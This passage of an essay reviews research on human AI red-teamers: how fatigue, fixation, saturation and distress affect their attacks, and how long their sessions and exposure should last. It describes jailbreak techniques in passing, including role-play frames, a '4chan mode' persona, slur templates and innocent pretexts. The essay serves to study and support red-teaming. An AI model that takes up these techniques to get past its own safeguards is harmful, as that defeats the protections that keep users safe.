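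Airports check more systematically, using software that adds pictures of fictional weapons to about 1–4% of the images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A red team could similarly slip known harmful answers into the material that its testers review. But Buser found that a reasonably reliable score requires about 100 of these tests per screener. If 2% of the answers were planted, each tester would have to review about 5,000 answers to complete 100 tests.

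### Four months at a real checkpoint

Buser and other colleagues then studied the same question at a working airport. They randomly assigned 50 screeners to either the usual 20-minute sessions or sessions of up to an hour. After four months, 41 had completed enough sessions to analyse. The researchers used the fictional weapons to measure detection.

The hit rate fell over a session only when screeners had to check many images a minute. Buser reports a similar finding by Meuter and Lacherez in 2016. In sessions of up to 30 minutes, the hit rate fell by two percentage points, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. In the four-month study, screeners who worked longer sessions did not report more distress. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes and allow more flexibility, since screeners differed markedly in how long they chose to work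 and how well they performed.

The screeners in the long-session group could stop early if they felt tired or unable to concentrate, so the results for the last quarter of an hour may come mainly from people who still felt fine. The study is therefore weak evidence that anybody can screen bags for an hour, but better evidence about a policy of setting an upper limit and letting people stop sooner.

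### Five hours of hacking

Breaking into a computer network takes longer than inspecting a bag and needs more improvisation, so it is closer to red-teaming an AI system. For *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, Dykstra and Paul (2018) surveyed people who do such work at the US National Security Agency. They count red-team penetration testing as the same kind of work, and AI red-teaming partly descends from these staged break-ins.

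At four sites, 126 operators completed 361 surveys over periods of three to five weeks. They rated their fatigue and frustration just before and just after an operation. Afterward, they also rated how demanding the work had been and how well they had done. The average operation lasted a little over five hours. Fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%.

In *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, a presentation of the same research, Paul and Dykstra add that fatigue and frustration "begin to compound after 5 hours". The survey is a weak basis for setting a time limit for red-teamers. Operators were not randomly assigned to short or long operations, and the long ones may have been long because they were difficult or going badly. The survey also did not compare these operations with five hours of ordinary office work, which tires people too.

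Paul and Dykstra also report that operators "always pull through with performance", but the survey relied on operators' ratings of their own performance. These ratings had almost no correlation with the operation's mental demand or the effort it took. The only clear correlation was with frustration, at −0.315, so the two ratings shared about 10% of their variation. Paul also concluded in C4ISRNET's *How long is too long for a cyber operation?* (2018) that the more frustrated operators were, the worse they thought they were doing.

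Much of a red-teamer's frustration probably comes from refusals. A skilled tester facing a well-defended model may feel they are doing badly, while a tester who keeps repeating an easy trick may feel productive. If so, a manager who asks testers how the work is going will learn more about their frustration than about their results.

### Later ideas are fewer but slightly more original

Research suggests that invention does not always decline steadily. In a common creativity test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. Their later ideas come more slowly but tend to be more original, a pattern psychologists have called the serial order effect since the 1950s.

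Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, gave 133 undergraduates ten minutes to think of unusual uses for a brick. Three raters scored the ideas for creativity from 1 to 5, reading them in alphabetical order so that they could not tell early ones from late ones. The students produced 13.6 ideas each on average. They produced ideas fastest in the first two minutes, and their pace then dropped rapidly, but the creativity ratings rose over time and began to flatten near the end.

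The improvement is small. *"Robust" but Tiny* (Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly, 2026) calculates that time explained about 5% of the variation in the brick ratings. It also reanalyses 4,752 ideas from 202 people, who had spent two and a half minutes each on a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. The order in which the ideas came accounted for at most 3.5% of the variation in creativity. When human raters scored the ideas, each one scored about 0.04 points higher than the one before, or 1.6% of the average score. When a computer measured how far each idea's meaning was from the object, order accounted for only 0.1% of the variation.

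A tester's ideas can get better on average while the yield of new, working strategies falls. Suppose a tester has ten ideas in the first half hour, and two of them are new strategies that work. In the last half hour the tester has three ideas, and one is a new strategy that works. The success rate has risen from 20% to 33%, but the yield has fallen from two strategies to one.

Researchers disagree about why later ideas are better. The older explanation is that memory takes time to move from obvious associations to remote ones. Beaty and Silvia think people also direct the search, by suppressing obvious answers and by switching to another kind of idea when one runs out. They found that ideas improved less over time in students who did well on intelligence tests, and that the highest scorers' first ideas were about as good as their last. These students took no longer than the others to produce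 a first idea, so it seems unlikely that they were silently working through the obvious ones.

Beaty and Silvia also cite experiments from 2007 in which Gilhooly and colleagues asked people to think aloud while finding uses for an object. About 97% began by recalling uses they already knew. Most later switched to a more productive method, such as imagining the object in pieces and finding uses for the parts, but many never did. On this account, extra time helps only if people use it to change their approach, so it would not help a red-teamer who spends three hours rewording the same request.

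The 2026 reanalysis suggests that managers would struggle to identify testers who improve with time and give them longer sessions. How much a person's ideas improved on one object was a poor predictor of how much they would improve on another, with a reliability of 0.31 at best. Demanding more ideas may not help either. Gonthier and Besançon (2024), in *It is not always better to have more ideas*, gave four such tasks to 595 people and found the serial order effect again, but participants who produced fewer ideas tended to have more original ones, both early and late.

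### Expecting to run out of good ideas

In *The creative cliff illusion*, Lucas and Nordgren (2020) found across eight studies that people expected their creativity to decline over a session, but on average it stayed the same or improved.

Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021) describes one of these studies, in which 165 people who had worked for charities spent five minutes thinking of ways to increase donations. Before starting, they predicted that their creativity would decline from minute to minute, but other people's ratings of their ideas went up. Another 191 people judged their creativity after finishing the task and also wrongly thought it had declined. Lucas and Nordgren think that people notice ideas becoming harder to produce and wrongly conclude that the ideas are getting worse.

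The belief that good ideas come early may lead people to give up too soon. Students and former students of The Second City, a comedy training school, had up to 15 minutes to write captions for a cartoon, with a $150 prize for the best. Those who held this belief submitted fewer captions, and professional comedians rated fewer of theirs as highly creative. Utley's *Expect Good Ideas to Come Late* quotes a BBC report that each extra point on a seven-point scale of this belief was associated with 18% fewer highly creative ideas. The researchers measured the belief but did not try to change it, so the people who held it may have been less funny to begin with.

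Experience with creative work reduces the illusion that creativity will decline. In another of the studies, with 163 participants, those who often did creative work expected their creativity to stay roughly level, which was still slightly too pessimistic. Telling people about the illusion also reduced it. Experienced red-teamers may therefore misjudge themselves less than the average participant did.

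Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*, tested how well people can predict their own ideas in advance. They asked 32 students to rank ten objects by how well they expected to do on each, and then gave them two minutes per object. The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings, pair by pair:

gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (all pairs, leaving out ties)

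The average was 0.19 for the number of ideas, 0.14 for their variety and −0.12 for their originality. So the students put about 59% of pairs in the right order for number, 57% for variety and 44% for originality, and the last figure was not reliably different from chance. They had a weak sense of how many ideas they would have and no reliable sense of how original those ideas would be. When a tester says they have run out of ideas, that is some evidence that new ones are coming slowly, but not that the next one will be poor.

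None of this means that testers should always carry on. *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015) found in seven earlier studies that people undervalue persistence in creative tasks, but Kellogg Insight's account of that work (2016) cautioned that it was not yet clear whether the results apply over hours, days or weeks. One of the 2020 studies found the same illusion over several days, although a task spread over several days is not the same as several full days of work.

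### Stuck on an earlier idea

People can also keep producing ideas that stay close to the first one. In *Design fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith demonstrated this with final-year engineering students and practising engineers. They asked for as many solutions as possible to problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. One group also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the required format, while a control group saw no drawing.

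People who had seen the drawing tended to reuse its features, including its flaws. Jansson and Smith called this fixation, "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". The drawing came with the brief, before anyone had done any work, so tiredness cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that examples led people to produce fewer categories of idea and more ideas resembling the examples, but that the ideas were also more novel. If red-teaming works the same way, a tester who reads a colleague's successful attacks may come up with novel versions of them while the campaign covers fewer kinds of attack.

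It is less clear why examples narrow people's ideas. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of 16 engineering students, contrasts unconscious conformity with a simpler explanation, that designers may repeat certain features because those are the most likely to come to mind. Two red-teamers may likewise both ask for a confession letter because it is an obvious thing to try, not because one copied the other. Studies of this kind therefore need a comparison group that has seen no examples.

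A red-teamer may be more likely to fixate on a method of their own that has worked. The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied this in the 1940s. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the biggest jar, pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and then enough to fill the third jar twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

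Luchins gave people several problems that could be solved by the same method, then asked them to measure 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3 units. The familiar method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Many people who had practised the long method missed the short one, which people without the practice usually found. Luchins also used a problem that the long method could not solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Some people who had practised the long method failed to find the answer, 28 − 3.

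A chatbot resembles the 20-unit problem while one trick keeps working on it, and the 25-unit problem once that trick has been patched. *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks* proposes similar puzzles as another way to study fixation in designers. They might also suit research on red-teamers, because researchers can plant the easier solution and see who finds it.

### Willpower as a fuel

The idea that a tester gradually uses up a supply of mental energy resembles ego depletion, a once-popular theory that self-control runs down with use. According to the theory, a person who has resisted a temptation or forced themselves through a tedious task has less self-control left for the next one. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier version, and both then take a second test of self-control.

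Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) reports that an early meta-analysis found a strong effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but that the estimate fell below 0.1, and possibly to zero, once researchers corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results and ran credible replications. A 2016 replication by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect of 0.04. A 2021 replication by 36 laboratories, with about 3,500 participants, found 0.06.

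With an effect size of 0.6, a random person from the group that did the easier task would do better than a random person from the group that did the demanding task about 66% of the time. With an effect size of 0.1, that falls to 53%, barely better than chance.

These failures do not prove that long work is harmless, because the demanding task in such experiments usually lasts only minutes, and people do get tired over a day. But ego depletion is a poor reason to assume that testers start each morning with a fixed amount of willpower and lose some with every attack. A team that wants to know whether its testers' performance declines during the afternoon has to measure it.

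### From bricks and baggage to red-teaming

Except for the study that ran over several days, the invention tasks with known time limits lasted two to 15 minutes, which a red-teamer can easily spend on one conversation. A tester's ideas could become more original for the first ten minutes, as participants' ideas did in the brick task, and still become worse over the next six hours. The longest test of performance in the attention studies was the four-hour screening study. The hacking operations lasted longer, but Dykstra and Paul recorded how the operators felt, not whether their later decisions were worse.

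People in these laboratory tasks could list an idea, such as a use for a brick or a paperclip, and move on, while a red-teamer tries each idea against a model and is usually refused. The tester may learn something about the safeguards from a refusal, or may wrongly conclude that a good idea was bad when only the wording was at fault. Fixation could be weaker than in the laboratory, because a patch between sessions can push a fixated tester to try something new, or stronger, because a trick that still works rewards the tester for staying with it.

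In a creativity test, raters can give a high score to a use for a brick that nobody would ever try, but an attack has to work. A twentieth variation on a confession letter may succeed where a highly original attack fails. The serial order effect therefore predicts, at most, that later attacks will be more unusual, and whether more of them will succeed depends on the model.

The experiments also used mild tasks, such as thinking of ideas for a charity or a cartoon, which are unlikely to upset anyone. A red-teamer may spend the same time writing in the voice of a child abuser or reading instructions for suicide. Any resulting distress could reduce a tester's attention or willingness to continue, and these experiments would not detect that effect.

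Some of these findings probably apply to red-teaming better than others. Testers who judge whether answers are harmful make one yes-or-no decision after another, as baggage screeners do, so they may well become reluctant to flag violations once violations are rare. The water-jar experiments also seem close to red-teaming, because participants became attached to a method that had worked for them. NSA operators, online brainstormers and students all had trouble judging the quality of their own work, so when a tester feels out of ideas, it would be reasonable for the red team to check the log to see whether the last hour's attacks were new ideas that failed or old ones reworded.

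## What studies of AI red-teaming show about testers over time

A search of the published research found no study that measured how the yield or breadth of the same AI red-teamers' work changed over hours or weeks. One may exist, and AI companies may have the figures in their own logs. The published studies cover either a single short session or a longer effort whose results nobody can match to how long each tester had been working.

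The gap exists despite the many papers on AI red-teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 works on the subject, 38 of them about human testers, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. But it focused on the instructions testers receive, and its experiments used language models as attackers, which don't get tired. Gillespie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "we know far too little about this work", and that still seems to be true of testers' stamina.

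The nearest equivalent is research on people attacking computer networks. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days breaking into a simulated company network. The released data include keystrokes, commands and notes, so somebody could check whether the attackers achieved less in the fifteenth hour than in the fifth.

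A companion paper on the design of the experiments, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), describes triggers planted in the network to draw attackers into biased decisions. One participant seemed to set off more of them towards the end of the 16 hours. Fatigue, frustration and time pressure might explain this, but the participant may not have come across the triggers earlier. The paper treats fatigue as a hypothesis that needs more research. The project also tried to overwhelm its attackers with stress, so even a clear decline might not apply to someone testing a chatbot.

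### Where the idea of creative fatigue comes from

Companies that sell well-being support are more confident. Zevo Health's *When creativity becomes a job requirement* (2026) presents creative fatigue among AI red-teamers as an established condition. It says that good ideas run short as "the brain's novelty-finding network shuts down under exhaustion", and that burnt-out red-teamers produce fewer new ideas. It names no study that counted red-teamers' ideas. It mentions research in which tired people solved creative puzzles better, but calls this misleading comfort for people who have to be inventive all day.

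A month earlier, Zevo Health's *The cost of thinking like a threat* (2026) had called the evidence for a high human toll "unequivocal". It quoted *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025), which describes red-teamers' unmet mental health needs as "a critical workplace safety concern". That position paper draws on earlier reports of distress among red-teamers and compares their work with that of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, but it does not measure any tester's attacks.

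Pendse and colleagues cite advice for journalists that trauma can leave people less intellectually agile and stuck on a few aspects of a story, and research linking persistent, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity. They infer that looking after red-teamers could lead to more inventive attacks, but call this "an empirically testable question for future research".

Even if the answer is yes, it would concern distress rather than working hours. A tester might lose their inventiveness after two days of writing as a child abuser but keep it through two months of testing for bank fraud. In the first case, a different assignment would help more than a shorter day.

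### Forty-five minutes against a chatbot

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recorded what testers did in a session and how it affected them. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and often assume that their graduates are less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, give responses that expressed this prejudice.

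The researchers first gave the participants 20 minutes of training and optional prompt templates, such as one asking the chatbot to play a bigoted character. The participants made 82 attempts, or about four each. Each attempt was a whole conversation, with 6.7 turns on average and 26 in the longest. The participants judged the results themselves, counting 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to classify.

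Most participants started slowly, with stalled conversations and failed prompts. Kim and colleagues report that after a first success, participants' attacks became markedly more sophisticated and succeeded markedly more often. The higher success rate is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because every attempt before the first success is by definition a failure, so the rate afterwards would almost certainly be higher even if people had learned nothing. The participants' accounts are more persuasive. One kept returning to the templates at first and then "got the hang of it".

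If testers do improve during their first session, the first hour is a poor baseline for measuring fatigue, because practice can hide it.

Participants also reused successful prompts, keeping the frame and changing the role, the setting or the person the chatbot was supposed to be talking to. One participant made eight attacks, five of them role-plays. The chatbot played the best friend of someone going on a blind date with a *jibangdae* graduate, then the organiser of a student programme, then a senior manager in his fifties with a new employee. If all five role-plays count as one strategy, the participant used at most four strategies across the eight attacks.

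Seventeen of the 20 people used this kind of role-play, in 37 of the 82 attacks, and it worked about 70% of the time. Another approach was to give the chatbot an innocent reason for the request, such as preparing a friend for the insults they might hear. It worked in all six attacks that used it. Six attacks are too few to show that this approach was better, but role-play was not clearly the most effective approach, even though it was the most popular.

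This looks like fixation, and it appeared within 45 minutes, too soon to be the fatigue of a long campaign. But the researchers had handed out role-play as a template, and most participants kept the templates open in another window while they worked. They may have copied from the templates, as people in Jansson and Smith's design experiments copied features of a drawing. The study had no comparison group without templates, so it can't show how much participants would have repeated themselves anyway. Repetition was also a reasonable approach, since the researchers had asked for harmful outputs and a familiar frame could produce more of them.

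Fourteen of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, and four found it adequate. Most were evidently willing to continue, although they rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10. This counts against limiting everyone to very short sessions, but it doesn't show that the participants would still have been inventive after three hours. They were also volunteers working on a subject they cared about, and several welcomed a rare chance to talk about it openly.

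### The distress that came with it

The same session upset people. Before and after the task, participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 and filled in a questionnaire about negative emotions. Kim and colleagues summarised the changes with Cohen's *d*, which in a before-and-after comparison like this one is

*d* = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The effect size *d* was about 1.1 for distress and about 1.0 for negative emotions. If the changes followed a bell curve, around 86% of participants would have ended the session more distressed than they began it. A large *d* of this kind means that the rise was consistent from person to person but not necessarily severe, because a rise of five points in nearly everybody would also give a large *d*.

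Participants also became more conscious of stigma (*d* of about 0.7) and thought less of their group's standing (*d* of about 0.5). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change detectably.

Five people had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. One participant described a successful attack as both hurtful and a source of pride. Another felt relieved when an attack failed, because the chatbot had defended people like them. A tester with such mixed feelings might send fewer prompts without being tired, and the reason would not appear in a log.

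The study had no control group, so nobody knows how participants would have felt after 45 minutes of reading the same insults on a web forum, or of attacking a chatbot about something unrelated to them. The participants were also targets of the prejudice they were testing for. Testers with no personal connection to it might have been less upset, but they might have had fewer ideas, since many attacks came from participants' own experiences. On the other hand, the researchers had turned away seven applicants with signs of possible trauma, and staff with training in counselling psychology watched for distress throughout, so a company that did neither might see worse reactions.

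The researchers did not follow up with participants after the session, though none reported lasting distress to them. The study therefore can't show whether distress would build up over further sessions or fade as people got used to the work.

The study also can't explain a falling yield, because it recorded no decline. A developer is unlikely to have patched a chatbot during a given 45 minutes, so changes in the model probably played little part. Distinguishing fatigue, fixation and saturation would require a much longer record than four attempts per person.

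### Crowdworkers who made hundreds of attacks

Anthropic's early crowdwork project, which ran from November 2021 to June 2022, came closer to the length of a real campaign. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States. Of the 324 people, 307 worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each task consisted of five conversations with a model, typically on five topics, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked.

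About 50 of the testers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, so a typical member of the busy group probably spent up to about 60 hours on the project. The output of these 50 people over time would be worth knowing.

Anthropic's public data set can't show how a tester's attacks change between their fifth hour and their fiftieth. According to its documentation, each attack comes with the tester's number, the model and the tester's rating of their own success, but no date or time. This is enough to compare testers with each other. If Anthropic still has the times, it could also compare each tester's early and late work with very little effort.

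Even then, the result might look better than it should. Workers who grew tired or ran out of ideas could stop accepting tasks, so those who made 600 attacks may be the ones who tire least. They may also have found the quickest way to get paid. Some workers used a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a particular letter, for some group, and they could produce attacks almost indefinitely by changing the group and the letter.

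Ganguli and colleagues attribute this partly to pay. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 per task, so faster workers earned more per hour. The result would look like fixation in a log, but a worker may have known better ideas and not used them because they would take longer. None of the four causes of falling yield includes this incentive. A team that pays by the attack should try paying by the hour before it concludes that its testers are fixated. Piece rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Korean participants also repeated themselves and they received a flat fee.

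Testers rated about 35% of attacks as successful, and some were consistently much better than others at drawing out harmful answers. But these ratings are rough. When three reviewers and the original tester rated the same 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale, their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

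The project partly separated the effect of the model from that of the tester. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random without telling them which one they had, so a difference between two models is unlikely to mean that one got better testers. But two of the four types of model had learned from attacks on an earlier one, so workers must have attacked them later on average, when some workers were more practiced or bored. The researchers adjusted for ability by giving each worker a single, fixed level of skill, which doesn't account for changes in a tester's performance over time, such as a decline between December and May.

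Saturation doesn't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic's staff tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that appear nowhere among the crowd's nearly 39,000 attacks. For instance, they could ask the model to go into "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for its abuse, and it would answer offensively in character.

### A well-being survey that missed the attackers

Ganguli and colleagues found that testers enjoyed the work and did not have significant negative emotions. But the only survey they give figures for went to a different group, the Upwork freelancers who reviewed finished attacks and rated how well the attacks had worked. The survey is therefore better evidence about reading attacks than about writing them, though Pendse and colleagues later took the project as a sign that red-teamers had felt positive about their task.

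It asked reviewers to rate ten feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Average ratings for unpleasant feelings were low, at 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for ashamed, while attentive averaged 1.73. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it if it looked too disturbing, which probably helped keep the unpleasant ratings low.

The researchers planned to survey reviewers after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, to see how their feelings changed over time. But they sent the survey by hand through a chat channel, and the answers came in irregularly. They received 49 responses from 15 people and reported only the overall averages, which would not show whether a reviewer was cheerful in the first week and miserable in the tenth. A team that wants to track its testers' well-being would do better to build the questions into the software that testers already use.

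### Public events

People take part in a public event, such as the one at DEF CON in 2023, for only a limited time, so researchers can't use it to track what happens to one tester over weeks. The event can still provide a large sample of testers who are new to the target, which most long campaigns lack.

If each visitor has one turn, those who test on Sunday are no more tired from testing than those who test on Friday, though the conference itself may have tired them. Provided the models stay the same, a decline in new strategies by Sunday would therefore point to saturation rather than fatigue. Fixation would be harder to exclude, because visitors who had never met could still all begin with the same well-known trick or pick it up from each other in the queue.

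Pendse and colleagues quote a tester at the 2023 event who said they got more interesting results from using "your own experience to attack the system". If that is generally true, 2,000 visitors should try a wider range of strategies than 20 professionals making the same number of attacks in total, because their experiences are more varied. Counting the strategies each person uses could test this.

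*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) used 26 interviews and observation at three public events to study how people are adapting red-teaming to generative AI. These methods suit questions about who should take part and when. Researchers would also need timestamped logs to find out whether participants slow down or repeat themselves during an event.

### Twenty rounds with and without repairs

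Before red-teaming chatbots became common, language researchers were already paying people to fool models in repeated rounds so they could train better models on the mistakes. This method, called dynamic adversarial data collection, resembles a red-teaming campaign in which developers regularly patch the model, although the content is usually harmless.

The longest of these studies, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), kept one model unrepaired for comparison. Mechanical Turk workers read short passages from old books and wrote statements that the passage either did or did not support. They earned a bonus whenever the model misjudged a statement and other workers confirmed the right answer. One statement that fooled the model was that the scientist Michael Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts".

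The researchers ran 20 rounds, each lasting about a day and collecting 550 statements per group. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on the statements collected so far. A second group faced the original model throughout, and a third wrote statements with no model to fool. Each worker could join only one group, and all three groups worked at the same time of day.

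The share of statements that fooled the original model stayed roughly level for all 20 rounds, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell. The groups differed only in whether the model changed, so the retraining must have caused most of the decline. Without the group that worked against the original model, Wallace and colleagues could not have ruled out that workers in general were losing interest. Meta's count of prompts per hour had no such comparison.

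Different workers took part in different rounds, though, so the flat line does not show that people can attack a model for 20 days without tiring. The average could stay level even if each worker got worse, because new people were joining. More than 100 people contributed to each group over the whole study, and the researchers attributed the ups and downs between rounds to differences in workers' ability.

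The measure also wouldn't detect fatigue in a worker who wrote half as many statements an hour but fooled the model with the same share of them. Like any success rate, it counts a repeated trick the same as a new one, so it can't rule out saturation or fixation either.

The researchers also measured repetition by comparing each statement with the most similar other statement in the same group's data and scoring the overlap in wording. A lower score means more variety. The average was 41.9 for the group with the unchanging model and 39.5 for the group with the retrained one, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. Sentences also grew more complex from round to round when the model was retrained, and stayed about the same when it wasn't.

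That fits the idea that repairs push testers out of their habits, since testers have reason to repeat a trick only while it still earns a bonus. Tava found something similar with an automated attacker, whose attacks stayed varied for longer when the target was also learning. But overlap in wording is only a rough measure of whether testers are reusing a strategy. Trying to fool a reading-comprehension model is also different from red-teaming that requires people to spend the day imagining crimes.

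### A small team against a hate-speech filter

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used a smaller and better trained team on much nastier material. Over four rounds, 20 annotators wrote most of about 41,000 short texts to trick a model that sorted hateful from harmless content. The researchers retrained the model after each round. The share of attempts that tricked it fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth.

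The study had no unchanged model for comparison, but it did have a fixed set of tests that the annotators had not written. The model's accuracy on these rose from 60% to 95%. Annotator fatigue could not have caused that rise, so the model had improved.

The annotators' work did not obviously get worse. Models scored lower on texts from later rounds, which suggests that the annotators were writing harder material by the end. However, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses to try in the second round, and from the third round asked them to look for inspiration on real hate sites. The study therefore can't separate the annotators' own stamina from the effect of getting new ideas every round. That distinction may not matter to a red team that wants to keep its testers productive.

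In the second round, several of these annotators also used templates, writing sentences with a fixed form and changing only the group under attack. They explained in discussions that they wanted to cover many groups and to raise their scores by exploiting the model's weaknesses as fully as possible. Vidgen and colleagues then banned templates. Even trained annotators under expert supervision can repeat a template because the scoring system rewards it, without being tired or short of ideas.

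The same round showed a risk of training a model on a red team's attacks. At first the new model did very well on test texts by annotators who had also supplied its training texts. Its performance dropped substantially on texts by annotators whose work the researchers had kept out of the training data, because it had partly learned how particular people write.

If each patch in a long campaign trains the model against the testers' usual attacks, a team of veterans would look exhausted. Their attacks would fail more often even if the testers were as fresh and inventive as ever, while a newcomer might still get through. The decline would come from the model becoming safer against those testers than against anyone else, not from fatigue or fixation.

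Vidgen and colleagues responded by always testing the model on work from some people who had contributed nothing to its training data. A red team could do the same by keeping one or two testers' attacks out of the training data until it has measured the patched model against them. If those testers still break the model as easily as before while everyone else's success rate has halved, the model has mostly learned to recognise the testers whose attacks it was trained on.

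## Setting hours for the session, the week and the campaign

Anyone planning a campaign has to decide how long each session lasts, how many sessions a tester does in a week, and how many hours each tester spends on the campaign in total. Microsoft's guide *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends working out how much time each tester should spend and putting that in the instructions, but it doesn't suggest specific numbers. It notes that adversarial testing may take longer than testing ordinary use.

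Managers therefore have to borrow limits from similar jobs, look at how long successful attacks have taken, and do some arithmetic.

### How long a session should last

Software testers have a standard session that red teams could copy. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Bach (2000) described how he and his brother James led a team that looked for bugs without a script. The testers followed hunches, which made it hard to know what anyone had done, so the brothers divided the work into uninterrupted sessions with no email, meetings or phone calls. Each session had a stated aim and ended in a written report. A normal session lasted about 90 minutes, a short one 45 minutes and a long one two hours.

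The 90-minute length is a custom. Bach didn't compare it with 60 minutes or three hours, and he didn't time sessions strictly, because he didn't want to care more about the clock than about good testing. The length suited the manager, who discussed each session with the tester afterwards and found a short block easier to review than several days of work. Some tasks didn't fit this length, and testers spent a whole day on one session more often than Bach had expected, so he changed the reporting format to let them record the day as a single session.

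Bach's records of the working day are more useful to a red team. An eight-hour day has room for just over five 90-minute sessions. Bach expected three, to leave time for other work, but over two months his testers averaged about two. They spent 61% of their time on work outside sessions. Bach suspected some continuing obstacle and did not consider whether the testers were tired. A manager who plans for eight hours of attacks a day may get three hours, even if the testers work hard all day.

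Public red-teaming events set the length of a turn by the number of laptops and visitors, not by how long people can concentrate, so it is no guide to how long a professional should work. For example, an event with 100 laptops that is open for 20 hours over a weekend can give 2,000 visitors one hour each. If 4,000 people come, the organisers will have to cut each turn to half an hour.

Employers may limit how long content moderators look at disturbing material each day. Such a limit is meant to protect the moderators, so measuring their accuracy can't justify it. Moderators who are as accurate in their sixth hour as in their first could still be sleeping badly because of what they saw. To base the limit on measurement, an employer would have to compare the health of moderators who work under different limits. An employer who copies another company's limit is following custom, though the limit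 may be sensible.

The best data on session length come from airport baggage screeners, whose performance did not fall over an hour. Most of the testers in the Korean chatbot study also wanted more than their 45 minutes. Neither result shows that 90 minutes is the best length for red-teaming, but both are evidence against a limit of 20 or 30 minutes for ordinary material. Very short sessions would also interrupt long conversations with the model, and testers would spend part of the next session working out where they had left off.

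### Two kinds of weekly limit

A weekly limit can protect the quality of the work or the health of the person doing it. A manager concerned with quality can look at the log and stop adding hours when the extra ones produce little. Protecting health requires knowing how the testers are doing, because their logged results may be excellent even when they are distressed. In the Korean study, participants' attacks improved during the same 45 minutes that their distress rose.

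Testing for cyber misuse mostly needs a limit on working hours based on performance. Oathout and colleagues recommend using the model as an attacker would, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. They score a conversation as a whole, because three partial answers may add up to a working tool. The tester has to remember a lot of detail and make careful technical judgements, but the material is rarely upsetting in itself.

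Some of these tasks take days. The system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The simulation tested the model's hacking ability, but a red-teamer checking a model's help with such an attack may have to follow much of the same work. It makes sense to schedule these sessions on consecutive days, because after a week away a tester would have to relearn where everything was.

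Testing for child abuse content needs a limit on exposure, even if the tester could be productive for much longer. The tester may have to imagine an abuser's request, write it and read the answer. Even if the model refuses, the tester has still had to write the request. Getting the model to comply may be the worst part of the day, whereas in cyber testing a success is often the most satisfying part. These sessions should be further apart, with other work between them.

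*Contiguous hours* are hours of exposure to harmful material without a break for other work. Suppose a tester spends two hours on child abuse prompts, two hours on bank fraud and another two on child abuse prompts. The longest contiguous stretch is two hours, but the day's exposure is four. An employer that limits only contiguous hours could schedule the same material all week with breaks for other work, so it needs daily and weekly limits too.

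The count should include all work that involves the material, such as studying how abusers write, labelling answers and writing the report. Otherwise a tester might reach the limit at noon and spend the afternoon rereading the morning's conversations to fill in a spreadsheet.

An exposure limit can make it impossible to find attacks that take a long time to develop. At two hours a week, a tester would need ten weeks to spend 20 hours on an attack. Testers can instead develop the attack on a harmless secret, such as the murderer's name in the publisher's novel, and then try it briefly on the disturbing subject. This will miss some attacks, because developers may guard subjects differently. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's testers needed five hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content.

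### Attacks that take hours or days to find

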